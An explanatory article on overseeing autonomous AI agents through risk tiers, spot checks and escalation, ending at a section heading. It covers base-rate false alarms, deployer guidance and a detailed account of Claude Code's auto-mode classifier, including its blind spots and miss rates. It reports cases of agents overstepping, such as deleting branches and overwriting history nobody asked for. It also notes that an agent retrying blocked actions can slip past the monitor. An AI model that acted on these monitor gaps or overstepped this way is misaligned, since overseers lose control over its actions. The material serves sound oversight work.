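# Risk-based spot checks and automatic escalation in the oversight of autonomous AI agents

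## What spot checks and automatic escalation are

Spot checks and automatic escalation are two ways to supervise AI agents that act faster than people can read. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions (running commands, sending messages, changing records) with little or no step-by-step direction. In a *spot check*, someone reviews a selection of agents' actions, usually afterward. An *escalation* happens when a rule, a classifier or the agent itself passes a particular action or session to a person.

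Even in ordinary programming work, an agent can take so many actions that people have to choose which ones to review. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, collected 4,265 sessions that 43 developers ran with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The average session contained 101 tool calls, the steps in which an agent runs a command, reads a file or edits one. Half the sessions had 25 calls or fewer, and one in a hundred had 1,438 or more. Three tools accounted for over 80% of the calls, so a session of a hundred actions is mostly reading, editing and running commands, but one of those commands may delete the wrong directory or send data where it shouldn't go.

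A person could check every tool call in a single session. At ten seconds each, 100 calls take about 17 minutes. This is impractical for a large product. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) counted 775 million tool calls in a sample of one week's traffic on GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent. Checking each for ten seconds would take about 2.15 million hours, or a week's work for some 54,000 people, and ten seconds is too short to judge a command whose meaning depends on the twenty before it.

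An *action* is a step by which an agent affects something outside itself, usually a tool call. A *transcript* is the record of a session's instructions, actions and their results, plus the agent's reasoning if the operator keeps it. A *monitor* is software, often another language model, that reads actions or transcripts and flags suspicious ones. A *gate* is a check that an action must pass before it runs. A monitor can serve as a gate only if it reads each action in time to stop it, which rules out a monitor that reads transcripts overnight.

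### Four arrangements

The most cautious arrangement is to require approval before each consequential action. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a human checkpoint as a point where execution pauses until a person gives permission or other input. Claude Code asks for approval before every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In principle, nothing harmful runs without someone's consent. But people stop paying close attention to requests that are nearly always fine, a decline known as *approval fatigue*, and Claude Code's users approve nearly all the requests they receive.

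Under escalation of exceptions, most actions run unattended and a trigger flags the rest. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines the automatic part as monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a person. Claude Code's optional auto mode works roughly this way. A classifier reads each tool call before it runs, allowing those that look safe and blocking those that look risky. If the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, the user eventually gets a prompt. The agent can also trigger escalation itself by stopping to ask, but this is a limited safeguard because agents mostly stop for other reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 11% of the times Claude Code stopped itself were to request approval or confirmation before an action.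 The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

In sampling afterwards, a reviewer reads some share of the transcripts (the *sampling rate*) once the agent has finished working. This cannot prevent anything in the sessions it covers, but the agent doesn't have to wait for review. The reviewer also sees the whole run at once, and so is more likely to notice a suspicious sequence of individually innocent steps.

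Finally, a person can review only the finished result, as programmers do when they read a proposed change before accepting it. This takes little time, but it misses anything the agent did that doesn't show in the result. For example, an agent could copy a confidential file to an outside server while still producing good code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. Reviewers often don't read even the output in full. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found developers using passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

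Besides reviewing the agent's work afterwards, those developers set limits before giving it a task, planned the work with it and watched some of it live. Combinations like this are normal, and whoever designs one has to decide what to check, what should bring in a person, and how much human time to spend.

The choice of what to check depends largely on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 randomly drawn tool calls from its public API and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. A fixed rule (always ask before a payment), a monitor's suspicion score, or the agent's own uncertainty may trigger escalation to a person.

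The question of human time gets the least attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. The second may be less safe, because by the three-hundredth routine request the reviewer is approving out of habit. Turan simulated this effect on 125 hand-labelled actions. In one version, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20%. Escalating everything let through 57% of the dangerous actions, while escalating 64% of the actions let through 42%. These percentages follow from the assumed fatigue curve and no people took part, so they are no guide to real reviewers. The mechanism is still plausible, because a needless escalation uses up attention that a later one may need. *Risks and Controls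 for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by period and by *risk tier* (a class of actions that get the same treatment because their possible harm is similar). The human time available under such a limit is the *review budget*.

### Why most alarms are false

Three rates describe how well a check works. *Recall* is the share of bad actions that it catches; the rest are misses. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. *Coverage* is the share of all actions that some check, human or automatic, looks at. Coverage is the easiest of the three to raise and to misread, since it can reach 100% when a model has read every action and no person has read any.

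None of these gives the share of alarms that are real, which is the number a reviewer cares about. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions in a week, and 1 in 1,000 is bad. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of the 100 bad actions and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The reviewer receives 1,089 alarms, of which 90, or about 8%, are real.

In general, if $b$ is the share of actions that are bad (the *base rate*), $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

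$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}.$$

The numerator counts bad actions caught. The denominator adds the harmless actions flagged by mistake, and because $1-b$ is close to 1 when harm is rare, even a small $F$ can swamp everything else. With recall held at 90%, the formula gives:

| Share of actions that are bad | Real alarms per 100, false-positive rate 1% | Real alarms per 100, false-positive rate 0.1% |
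|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 47 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 8 |

Catching more bad actions barely raises the share of alarms that are real. In the weekly example, a monitor that caught every bad action, with the same 1% false-positive rate, would raise that share from 8 to 9 in 100. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47 in 100. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in how well such software performs.

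If each alarm takes five minutes to review, 1,089 alarms take 91 hours. A single reviewer with 40 hours gets through 480 of them and, if they arrive in no useful order, finds about 40 of the 100 bad actions. The monitor and reviewer together therefore have a recall of about 40%, even though the monitor's own recall is 90%.

Measured results for agents look worse than this invented example. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors for sessions in which planted text had redirected an agent towards an attacker's goal. One detector scored 0.879 on a standard ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts were real, which is 12.2 false alerts for each true one. Those figures imply that it flagged hijacked sessions only about four times as often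 as harmless ones, compared with ninety times in the example above. At one hijack per thousand sessions, the same detector would produce roughly 250 false alerts for each true one. This problem tends not to show in published evaluations, because attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets in the work that Abbasi and colleagues audited.

It also matters whether a rate refers to actions or to sessions. A false-positive rate of 1% per action sounds low, but a harmless session of a hundred actions then has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm, if the errors are independent. (They usually aren't quite, since a monitor that dislikes one command will dislike it again.)

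All of this assumes that people agree on which actions are bad, which is less certain than the formula makes it look. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. The reviewers were simulated, but real teams also differ in their tolerance for risk, so any stated recall depends on whose labels it uses.

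### What triggers miss and samples find

For a known kind of harm, reviewing the actions that set off a trigger finds far more bad actions than reading transcripts at random, even though most of the alarms are false. In the weekly example, the 1,089 alarms contain 90 bad actions. A random sample of 1,000 actions would contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none, though the odds are better when an agent repeats the behaviour. When bad actions are rare, no random sample small enough to review would find nearly as many.

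A trigger recognises only what it was built or trained to recognise. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of agent sessions and tested them on another, with different tools and attacks. None ranked the new sessions better than chance. One type of detector scored 0.996 when trained and tested within the second collection, so the failure came from switching collections. An existing language-model monitor that had not been trained on either collection scored 0.930. But when using an open model and its standard decision rule, more than nine in ten of its alerts would still be false at a 2% attack rate.

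Suppose that one action in a hundred quietly switches off a failing test, and that nobody thought to write a rule against it. The monitor would never flag it, but a random sample of 1,000 actions would contain about ten cases, and an attentive reader would probably notice. Someone could then write a trigger so that the monitor checks all 100,000 actions for the same problem. A random sample also lets reviewers estimate how common a problem is without relying on what the monitor flags, and that estimate is used in the base-rate formula.

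Neither spot checks nor automatic escalation is good at finding rare harms that the monitor misses. In the weekly example, the monitor misses 10 bad actions among the 98,911 it does not flag. A reviewer reading unflagged actions at random, at five minutes each, would need over 800 hours on average to find one. Measuring recall for rare harms by sampling therefore takes a lot of reviewer time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes testing the overseers with constructed cases whose correct outcome is known, and with past cases that someone has judged again with enough time, then comparing those answers with what the overseers catch under a normal workload. This gives a figure for recall, although constructed cases can only contain the kinds of harm that someone has already imagined.

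### From every step to the exceptions

Early agents asked the user to authorize every action. AutoGPT, an open-source agent that became popular in 2023, ran without authorization only if the user switched on "continuous mode", which its user guide calls "NOT recommended" and potentially dangerous. Claude Code's default settings follow the same principle, which is reasonable when tasks are short and each person runs one agent.

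According to Anthropic, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, though the typical stretch stayed around 45 seconds. On Copilot in June 2026, Liu and colleagues found that 87% of calls to the model came from the agent continuing by itself and 13% from something a user had typed. One session in ten lasted about three hours or more. People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic estimated that a person had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Its first explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

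Some software engineers also began to run several agents in parallel on separate tasks, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend* describes. Step-by-step approval quickly becomes unworkable in this setup, because each agent must wait while its user attends to another. The practice may be less common than its enthusiasts suggest. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that, over 30 days, 84% of Claude Code users never ran more than two agents at a time, and only 4.7% reached four or more. For most users, then, long sessions have probably done more than parallel work to make checking every step impractical.

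*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms have moved beyond simple approve-or-reject gates. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can ask the user to confirm an action or hand control back so that a person can change the details before it runs. The paper also describes per-action oversight as "already showing strain" and cites Microsoft, which argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

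## Sorting agent actions by risk

Sending only higher-impact actions to a person requires deciding in advance which actions those are. Several bodies have published guidance on this for *deployers*, the organisations that use agents. Partnership on AI released its report on failure detection in September 2025, with authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) maintains a longer guide, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), whose current version draws on comments from more than 60 companies. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises its customers in *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* and *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*.

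### Six factors

The most obvious factor is severity, or how much damage a mistake would do. Partnership on AI's examples of high-stakes actions are tasks that affect someone's health or safety, messages that could create legal liability, and changes to critical code. Scheduling and summarising are low-stakes. Severity is easy to underrate when an agent repeats a small action. One mistaken £6 refund does little harm, but a thousand of them cost £6,000, so the total needs a limit as well as each refund.

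An action is reversible if someone can undo it. Partnership on AI treats payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. Actions through another company's service fall in between, since that company decides what it will undo. IMDA points out that a change can also become hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, such as when an agent agrees to a sale. Reversibility also depends heavily on arrangements the agent can't see. For example, deleting a table is disastrous only if the latest backup doesn't work.

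An action's reach is how far its effects extend beyond the agent's own workspace. Some tools work only inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment from which the agent cannot affect other systems. Others can access the organisation's internal systems or outside ones. According to IMDA, access to outside systems makes mistakes both more harmful, because the agent can leak data or overload another company's service, and more likely, because outside content can contain planted instructions. Software can fairly easily detect when an action goes outside a sandbox, and OpenAI's Codex uses this as a trigger for review.

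Even read-only actions are risky when the data is sensitive. As a baseline, AWS lets read-only operations run without approval, which is sensible for most source code but less so for medical files. When Anthropic had Claude rate tool calls for risk on a scale from 1 to 10, calls that retrieved patients' records averaged 4.4, while calls that deployed fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. An engineer can roll back a bad fix but can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis. Persistent memory adds to the risk because the agent can carry the data into later sessions.

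Risk also depends on whether the user asked for the action. A request makes a mistake less likely but no less damaging. Requests are often vague, though. "Clean up the old orders" might mean archiving or deleting them, and an agent that guesses wrong may have done something nobody authorised. IMDA lists unauthorised actions separately from erroneous ones, and its unauthorised actions include cases where an agent goes ahead without an approval that company policy requires.

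Finally, the situation may be unusual. IMDA gives the example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. AWS suggests looking at the time of day, the source of the request, how often similar requests arrive, and recent anomalies. Most unusual actions are harmless, and when a company first installs an agent nearly everything it does is new, so if novelty triggers escalation, people will have to review actions often at the start. IMDA still recommends refusing by default any new kind of action that has no approval policy.

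The deployer then has to turn these factors into a single risk level. IMDA calls risk a function of likelihood and impact but gives no formula, and a simple average works badly. Suppose a deployer scores each factor from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and an agent is about to wipe the company's product database, at the user's request, during normal working hours. The action scores 3 for severity and irreversibility, 2 for reach and 1 for everything else. The average is 1.8, below the middle of the scale. It is safer to use the highest score as the risk level. AWS does something similar by requiring approval for any action that is either high-risk or irreversible, although this means that even one-line emails need approval, since they can't be undone.

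### From factors to tiers

AWS sorts actions into three tiers. *Autonomous* actions are low-risk and reversible, and run without review. *Notify* actions carry medium risk and also run, but the system notifies an operator. *Approve* actions wait for a person's approval. A gateway enforces the tiers before the agent can act, and an automatic filter removes actions that clearly break policy, so reviewers mainly see ambiguous cases. If no reviewer answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action.

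The two Amazon pages differ on the middle tier. *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* calls for one reviewer's approval even for low-risk writes, whereas the three-tier page allows medium-risk actions to run, with a notification sent to somebody. This greatly affects the review budget, because an agent that updates records all day makes mostly low-risk writes. AWS leaves deployers to decide in their own risk policies whether one reviewer is enough for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

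IMDA describes how Dayos, which sells business automation software, sorted its internal IT tickets into three tiers. The company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent resolves about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, with only the requester involved, and a reviewer audits a sample of these biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

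Dayos seems too optimistic in reasoning that mistakes in the lowest tier do no lasting damage because every action there is reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset restores the account, but the impostor still knows whatever they read before the audit. IMDA's account leaves out how many tickets the reviewer reads and how many errors the audits have found, so it's hard to tell whether the tiers work.

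IMDA recommends that deployers require approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, atypical behaviour, and anything the user adds, such as purchases above a certain amount. It warns that alert fatigue can weaken these approvals, and suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. A reviewer who almost never objects, or who answers very quickly, may be approving without checking the action. But a good agent would also produce few rejections, so a deployer would need constructed test cases to tell the difference.

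These guides leave the important thresholds to the deployer. Partnership on AI offers its examples as illustrations, so the deployer still has to decide which stakes count as high. IMDA asks each organisation to judge whether the risk remaining after all its controls is tolerable.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies whole systems rather than individual actions, mostly by what the systems are for. Its human-oversight articles cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. They probably wouldn't cover a coding agent at an ordinary software company.

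*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, override the system and stop it, and the provider must help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article specifies how many reviewers are needed only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule has exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

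*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, report serious incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months. Deployers may organise their own staff and activities to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. Neither article specifies what share of a system's actions a person must look at. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Deployers control much of that context, including how many cases each reviewer gets.

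Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the parts that already apply include the bans on certain practices, the transparency rules and the obligations on providers of general-purpose models.

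### How risky agents' actions are in practice

The work a tier creates depends on how many actions fall into it. The best public estimate comes from Anthropic, which classified tool calls on its public API and put irreversible actions at 0.8%. Claude read each call with its context, including the conversation up to that point, and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant no consequences if something went wrong, and 10 meant possible substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores, and most groups scored low on risk. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

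If 0.8% of the 775 million tool calls in the sampled week of GitHub Copilot traffic were also irreversible, that would be about 6.2 million calls. Checking each of these for ten seconds would take about 17,000 hours, or a week's work for about 430 people, compared with 54,000 people to check every call. This is a rough guide at best, because the two populations differ (only about half of Anthropic's calls were for software engineering).

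A model can classify traffic that people aren't allowed to read for privacy reasons, and can do so on a scale that no team of people could manage. But its scores are better for comparing actions than for measuring their risk, because Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement and set no rigid criteria for each level. A score of 4.4 indicates more risk than 3.6, but neither corresponds to a defined amount of harm. Claude also couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, and Anthropic believes that many of the calls that seemed to steal data were evaluations. Claude couldn't see reviews that took place later in the customer's own software either. In the cases Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it concluded that no person was involved, but it sometimes wrongly concluded that one was. The true share of actions with a person involved may therefore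 be lower than 73%.

If Claude had wrongly labelled 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, more than half of the 0.8% of actions it labelled irreversible would be mistakes. Averages also hide a single dangerous call in a mostly harmless group, and Anthropic left out groups with too few calls or customers. The results are useful for deciding which kinds of action to examine more closely, but they cannot show that a particular action is safe.

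The same study found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

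That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are guarding against harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Another drawback of full auto-approval is that it removes the prompts before dangerous deletions as well as those before trivial edits. With risk tiers, a user could let edits run automatically and still be asked to approve deletions.

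### Ten actions of one agent

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to handle complaints about late deliveries, with instructions to refund the delivery charge and apologise. Under Amazon's three tiers, a deployer might sort its actions like this:

| Action | What decides the level | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's published delivery policy | Public information, changes nothing | Autonomous |
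| Calculate the refund in a sandbox | No effect outside the workspace | Autonomous |
| Draft an apology | The agent can rewrite it | Autonomous |
| Read the customer's order and address | Personal data, but the task requires it | Notify |
| Mark the order as late | Internal record, easy to correct | Notify |
| Rebook the delivery with the courier | Outside system, reversible until dispatch | Notify |
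| Refund the £6 delivery charge | A payment, though small and requested | Approve |
| Email the apology to the customer | Nobody can unsend it | Approve |
| Delete a customer record that looks like a duplicate | Irreversible, and nobody asked for it | Approve |
| Upload the customer's details to a tracking service the shop has never used | Personal data leaves the shop, in a new way, unasked | Approve |

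If the agent took each action once per complaint, the shop would have to approve four actions per complaint. With 200 complaints a day and 30 seconds per approval, this would take 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. The stricter baseline would also require approval for marking the order and rebooking the delivery, which would raise the total to 10 hours.

To save time, the shop could approve in advance all refunds of delivery charges up to £10 on orders that its records show as late, which would bring the total down to 5 hours. AWS calls this a *persistent trust grant* and advises deployers to limit each one to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and to keep it revocable. AWS also counts payments as higher-risk operations, so the shop would have to renew the grant regularly or do without it. A grant for all refunds would remove human oversight of them entirely.

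The usefulness of a review depends on what the reviewer can see as well as on the action's risk tier. If an agent proposes deleting a record as a duplicate, a reviewer who sees only two similar names can't judge any better than the agent whether the records match, however serious the deletion would be.

### Sequences and targets

Some harm comes only from a sequence of actions. Suppose the shop's agent copies a customer's order history into a working folder while drafting a reply, then shares the folder with the courier so that the driver can see the delivery instructions. Copying the history changes nothing outside the workspace, and the agent shares that folder every day. But together the two steps send the customer's order history to another company.

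A rule could require approval for any action that reaches an outside system once the agent has read personal data in that session. IMDA describes a related method, *taint tracing*, in which a deployer maps how untrusted data could move through an agent's workflows. The approval rule would catch the shared folder, but also every courier booking, because the agent always reads the address first. Those bookings alone would add 200 approvals a day, or another 1 hour and 40 minutes of work. An agent with persistent memory could still send the data without approval in a later session that never opened the original record. Partnership on AI says no single control can catch every problem, and recommends checks before an action, during it and across steps.

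The risk of a command also depends on its target. The same delete command can clear temporary files in one folder and destroy the only copy of a database in another, so a risk tier has to apply to an operation and a resource together. Remembered approvals make this harder, as IMDA shows with Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy. A developer might permanently approve a command that fetches a page of documentation, and a later command could begin the same way but then write an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again when a command looks suspicious, even if it resembles an approved one.

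Even careful matching works only if the command shows what it will affect. A command may run a script that contains the deletion, or a database called "test" may hold live customer data. Access controls avoid this problem because an agent without credentials for the live database cannot delete it, whatever the command looks like. IMDA prefers such limits to instructions in the agent's prompt.

### Fixed rules or a classifier

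Any fixed list of tiers will miss context that its writers didn't foresee. Srikumar, who leads the AI safety programme at Partnership on AI, argues in Tech Policy Press that relying on constraints alone means assuming someone can predict the failures, and that monitoring exists for the ones nobody predicted. For example, a rule about deletions doesn't account for a shop manager having asked for a particular deletion yesterday, or for the shop's auditors having just told everyone to keep their records.

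A language model can read the conversation and weigh such things, but it is less predictable than a rule. It may rate the same action differently when the wording around it changes, and nobody can list in advance everything it will let through. AWS warns that if the classifier reads the same untrusted emails and web pages as the agent, text that an attacker planted there could cause it to rate a dangerous action as low-risk. AWS therefore has fixed rules make the final decision and treats a model's rating as an optional input. IMDA also leans towards fixed rules for higher-risk actions, but considers models more effective where a risk is hard to define, as with harmful content. Claude Code's auto mode leaves more of the decision to the model, which is given written rules on what to block.

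A deployer could combine fixed rules with a classifier that can raise an action's risk level but never lower it. A manipulated classifier then couldn't let through anything the rules would have stopped. But the classifier also couldn't remove needless approvals, so a £6 refund would stay in the queue even when the conversation makes it obvious that the shop owes the customer the money. To avoid these delays, the deployer has to let the classifier lower some levels, and small refunds are much safer to start with than deletions.

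## Claude Code: from permission prompts to an automatic check

Claude Code uses a classifier to waive human approval for far more than small refunds. This feature, called auto mode, has been the default for new sessions on most plans since August 2026. Anthropic has published error rates for both the classifier and people answering the old permission prompts.

### How the prompts wore out

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Users were approving 93% of prompts by March 2026 and 97% by August. Users would also approve most prompts from a good agent, so their efforts to avoid the prompts are clearer evidence of fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without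 approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic first tried a sandbox that let the agent write inside its workspace without asking but denied it network access by default. This cut prompts by 84%. However, users had to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and any task that needed the network broke the isolation. The alternative was a setting named "dangerously skip permissions", which took no effort to use but gave no protection. Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for people who were already using that setting.

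Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for business teams and opened it to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, it is the default in recent versions for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that have applied a configuration for US health-privacy law. Users can switch back to manual approval at any time.

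### An action's path through the tiers

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the project's code). The agent searches the code, edits two files, runs the tests, and then tries to delete every branch on the shared server whose name matches a pattern. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes a case much like this attempted deletion.

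Claude Code applies the developer's own rules first. A deny rule blocks any action that matches it, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action through. When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

If no rule settles the matter, the action falls into one of three tiers described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Tools that can't change anything, such as code search, run at once. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control, the system that records every change to the code. (The current version makes an exception for certain sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings.) Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell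 commands, web requests and calls to outside services. In the example, the test run and the deletion both go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a language model gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to allow the action, it runs. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the system spends time on reasoning only when there is some sign of danger.

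In both stages the classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and any standing instructions the user keeps in a project file. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because an agent could argue persuasively that a bad action is fine. It doesn't read the results of tool calls either, since web pages and files can contain planted instructions. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

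This restriction can hide relevant evidence from the classifier. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. But when Anthropic showed the classifier everything, it did worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. When shown only the tool calls, it caught the most overreach but also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

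The block rules, of which there were more than twenty in March 2026 and are many more now, fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying data or sending it out | Mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data to an outside service |
| Weakening security | Switching off logging, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code from an unknown source, searching for usable passwords |
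| Bypassing review or affecting others | Deploying to live systems, changing jobs the agent didn't create |

The classifier doesn't always block an action that matches one of these rules. It next checks for a listed exception, such as installing software that the project already declares, and then for the user's consent. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" isn't an instruction. Permission to delete branches counts only if the user also says which ones. So the classifier should block the branch deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

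Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push until I've looked". The classifier then blocks matching actions even if its standard rules would allow them. But it finds the limit by rereading the transcript each time, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, while a deny rule stays in force.

### When auto mode calls a person

After a block, the session normally continues. The agent receives the classifier's reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task. The user sees a notification and can approve the action afterwards. Auto mode pauses and goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. It resumes when the user approves the action in that prompt. An unattended run may have no one to ask. Anthropic originally ended such runs at the limit, but now the action stays blocked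 and the agent keeps working.

The limits are high enough that false alarms rarely reach them. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, an agent would make 5,000 harmless calls on average before reaching twenty false blocks, and three in a row would be rare unless it kept retrying the same command.

The trigger is weaker protection against an agent that keeps overreaching, because it counts only the actions the classifier catches. Suppose an agent tries three dangerous ways of reaching its goal, and each has an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the miss rate in the same tests. The classifier blocks all three with probability $0.83^3 = 0.57$, so there is a 43% chance that at least one gets through before the user hears of it. Real agents usually choose something safer after a block, but a block that lets the agent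 try again still protects less than one that stops it.

A large number of blocks doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier is working, though companies sometimes read it that way. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business software company, included at least one block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". False positives alone could produce a similar figure. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 25 calls, the median in the *TraceLab* collection, has a 9.5% chance of at least one false block even if the agent does nothing wrong. Someone at Gusto would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to find out whether the blocks were justified.

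### What the March tests measured

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

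The second stage can only release actions that the first would have blocked, so it always lowers false positives and can never lower misses. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common overeager actions are. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is overeager. Among 10,000 calls, adding the second stage would reduce the number of harmless calls blocked from about 849 to about 40, and the number of overeager calls blocked from about 9 of 10 to about 8. About 1 block in 6 would then be justified, compared with about 1 in 90 with the first stage alone.

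The 17% is a rough estimate because it rests on so few cases. It corresponds to 9 misses out of 52. The standard error of a share $p$ measured on $n$ cases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{52}} \approx 0.05,$$

so a 95% interval extends about ten percentage points either way. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives a range of 9% to 30%. The classifier might miss one overeager action in eleven or nearly one in three.

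More cases of the same kind would narrow this range, but they wouldn't remove the bias in how Anthropic found them. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to detect. If so, the true miss rate could be higher than the interval suggests.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the agent overwrites the branch's history, which the user never mentioned. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no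 fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Tests with vague requests

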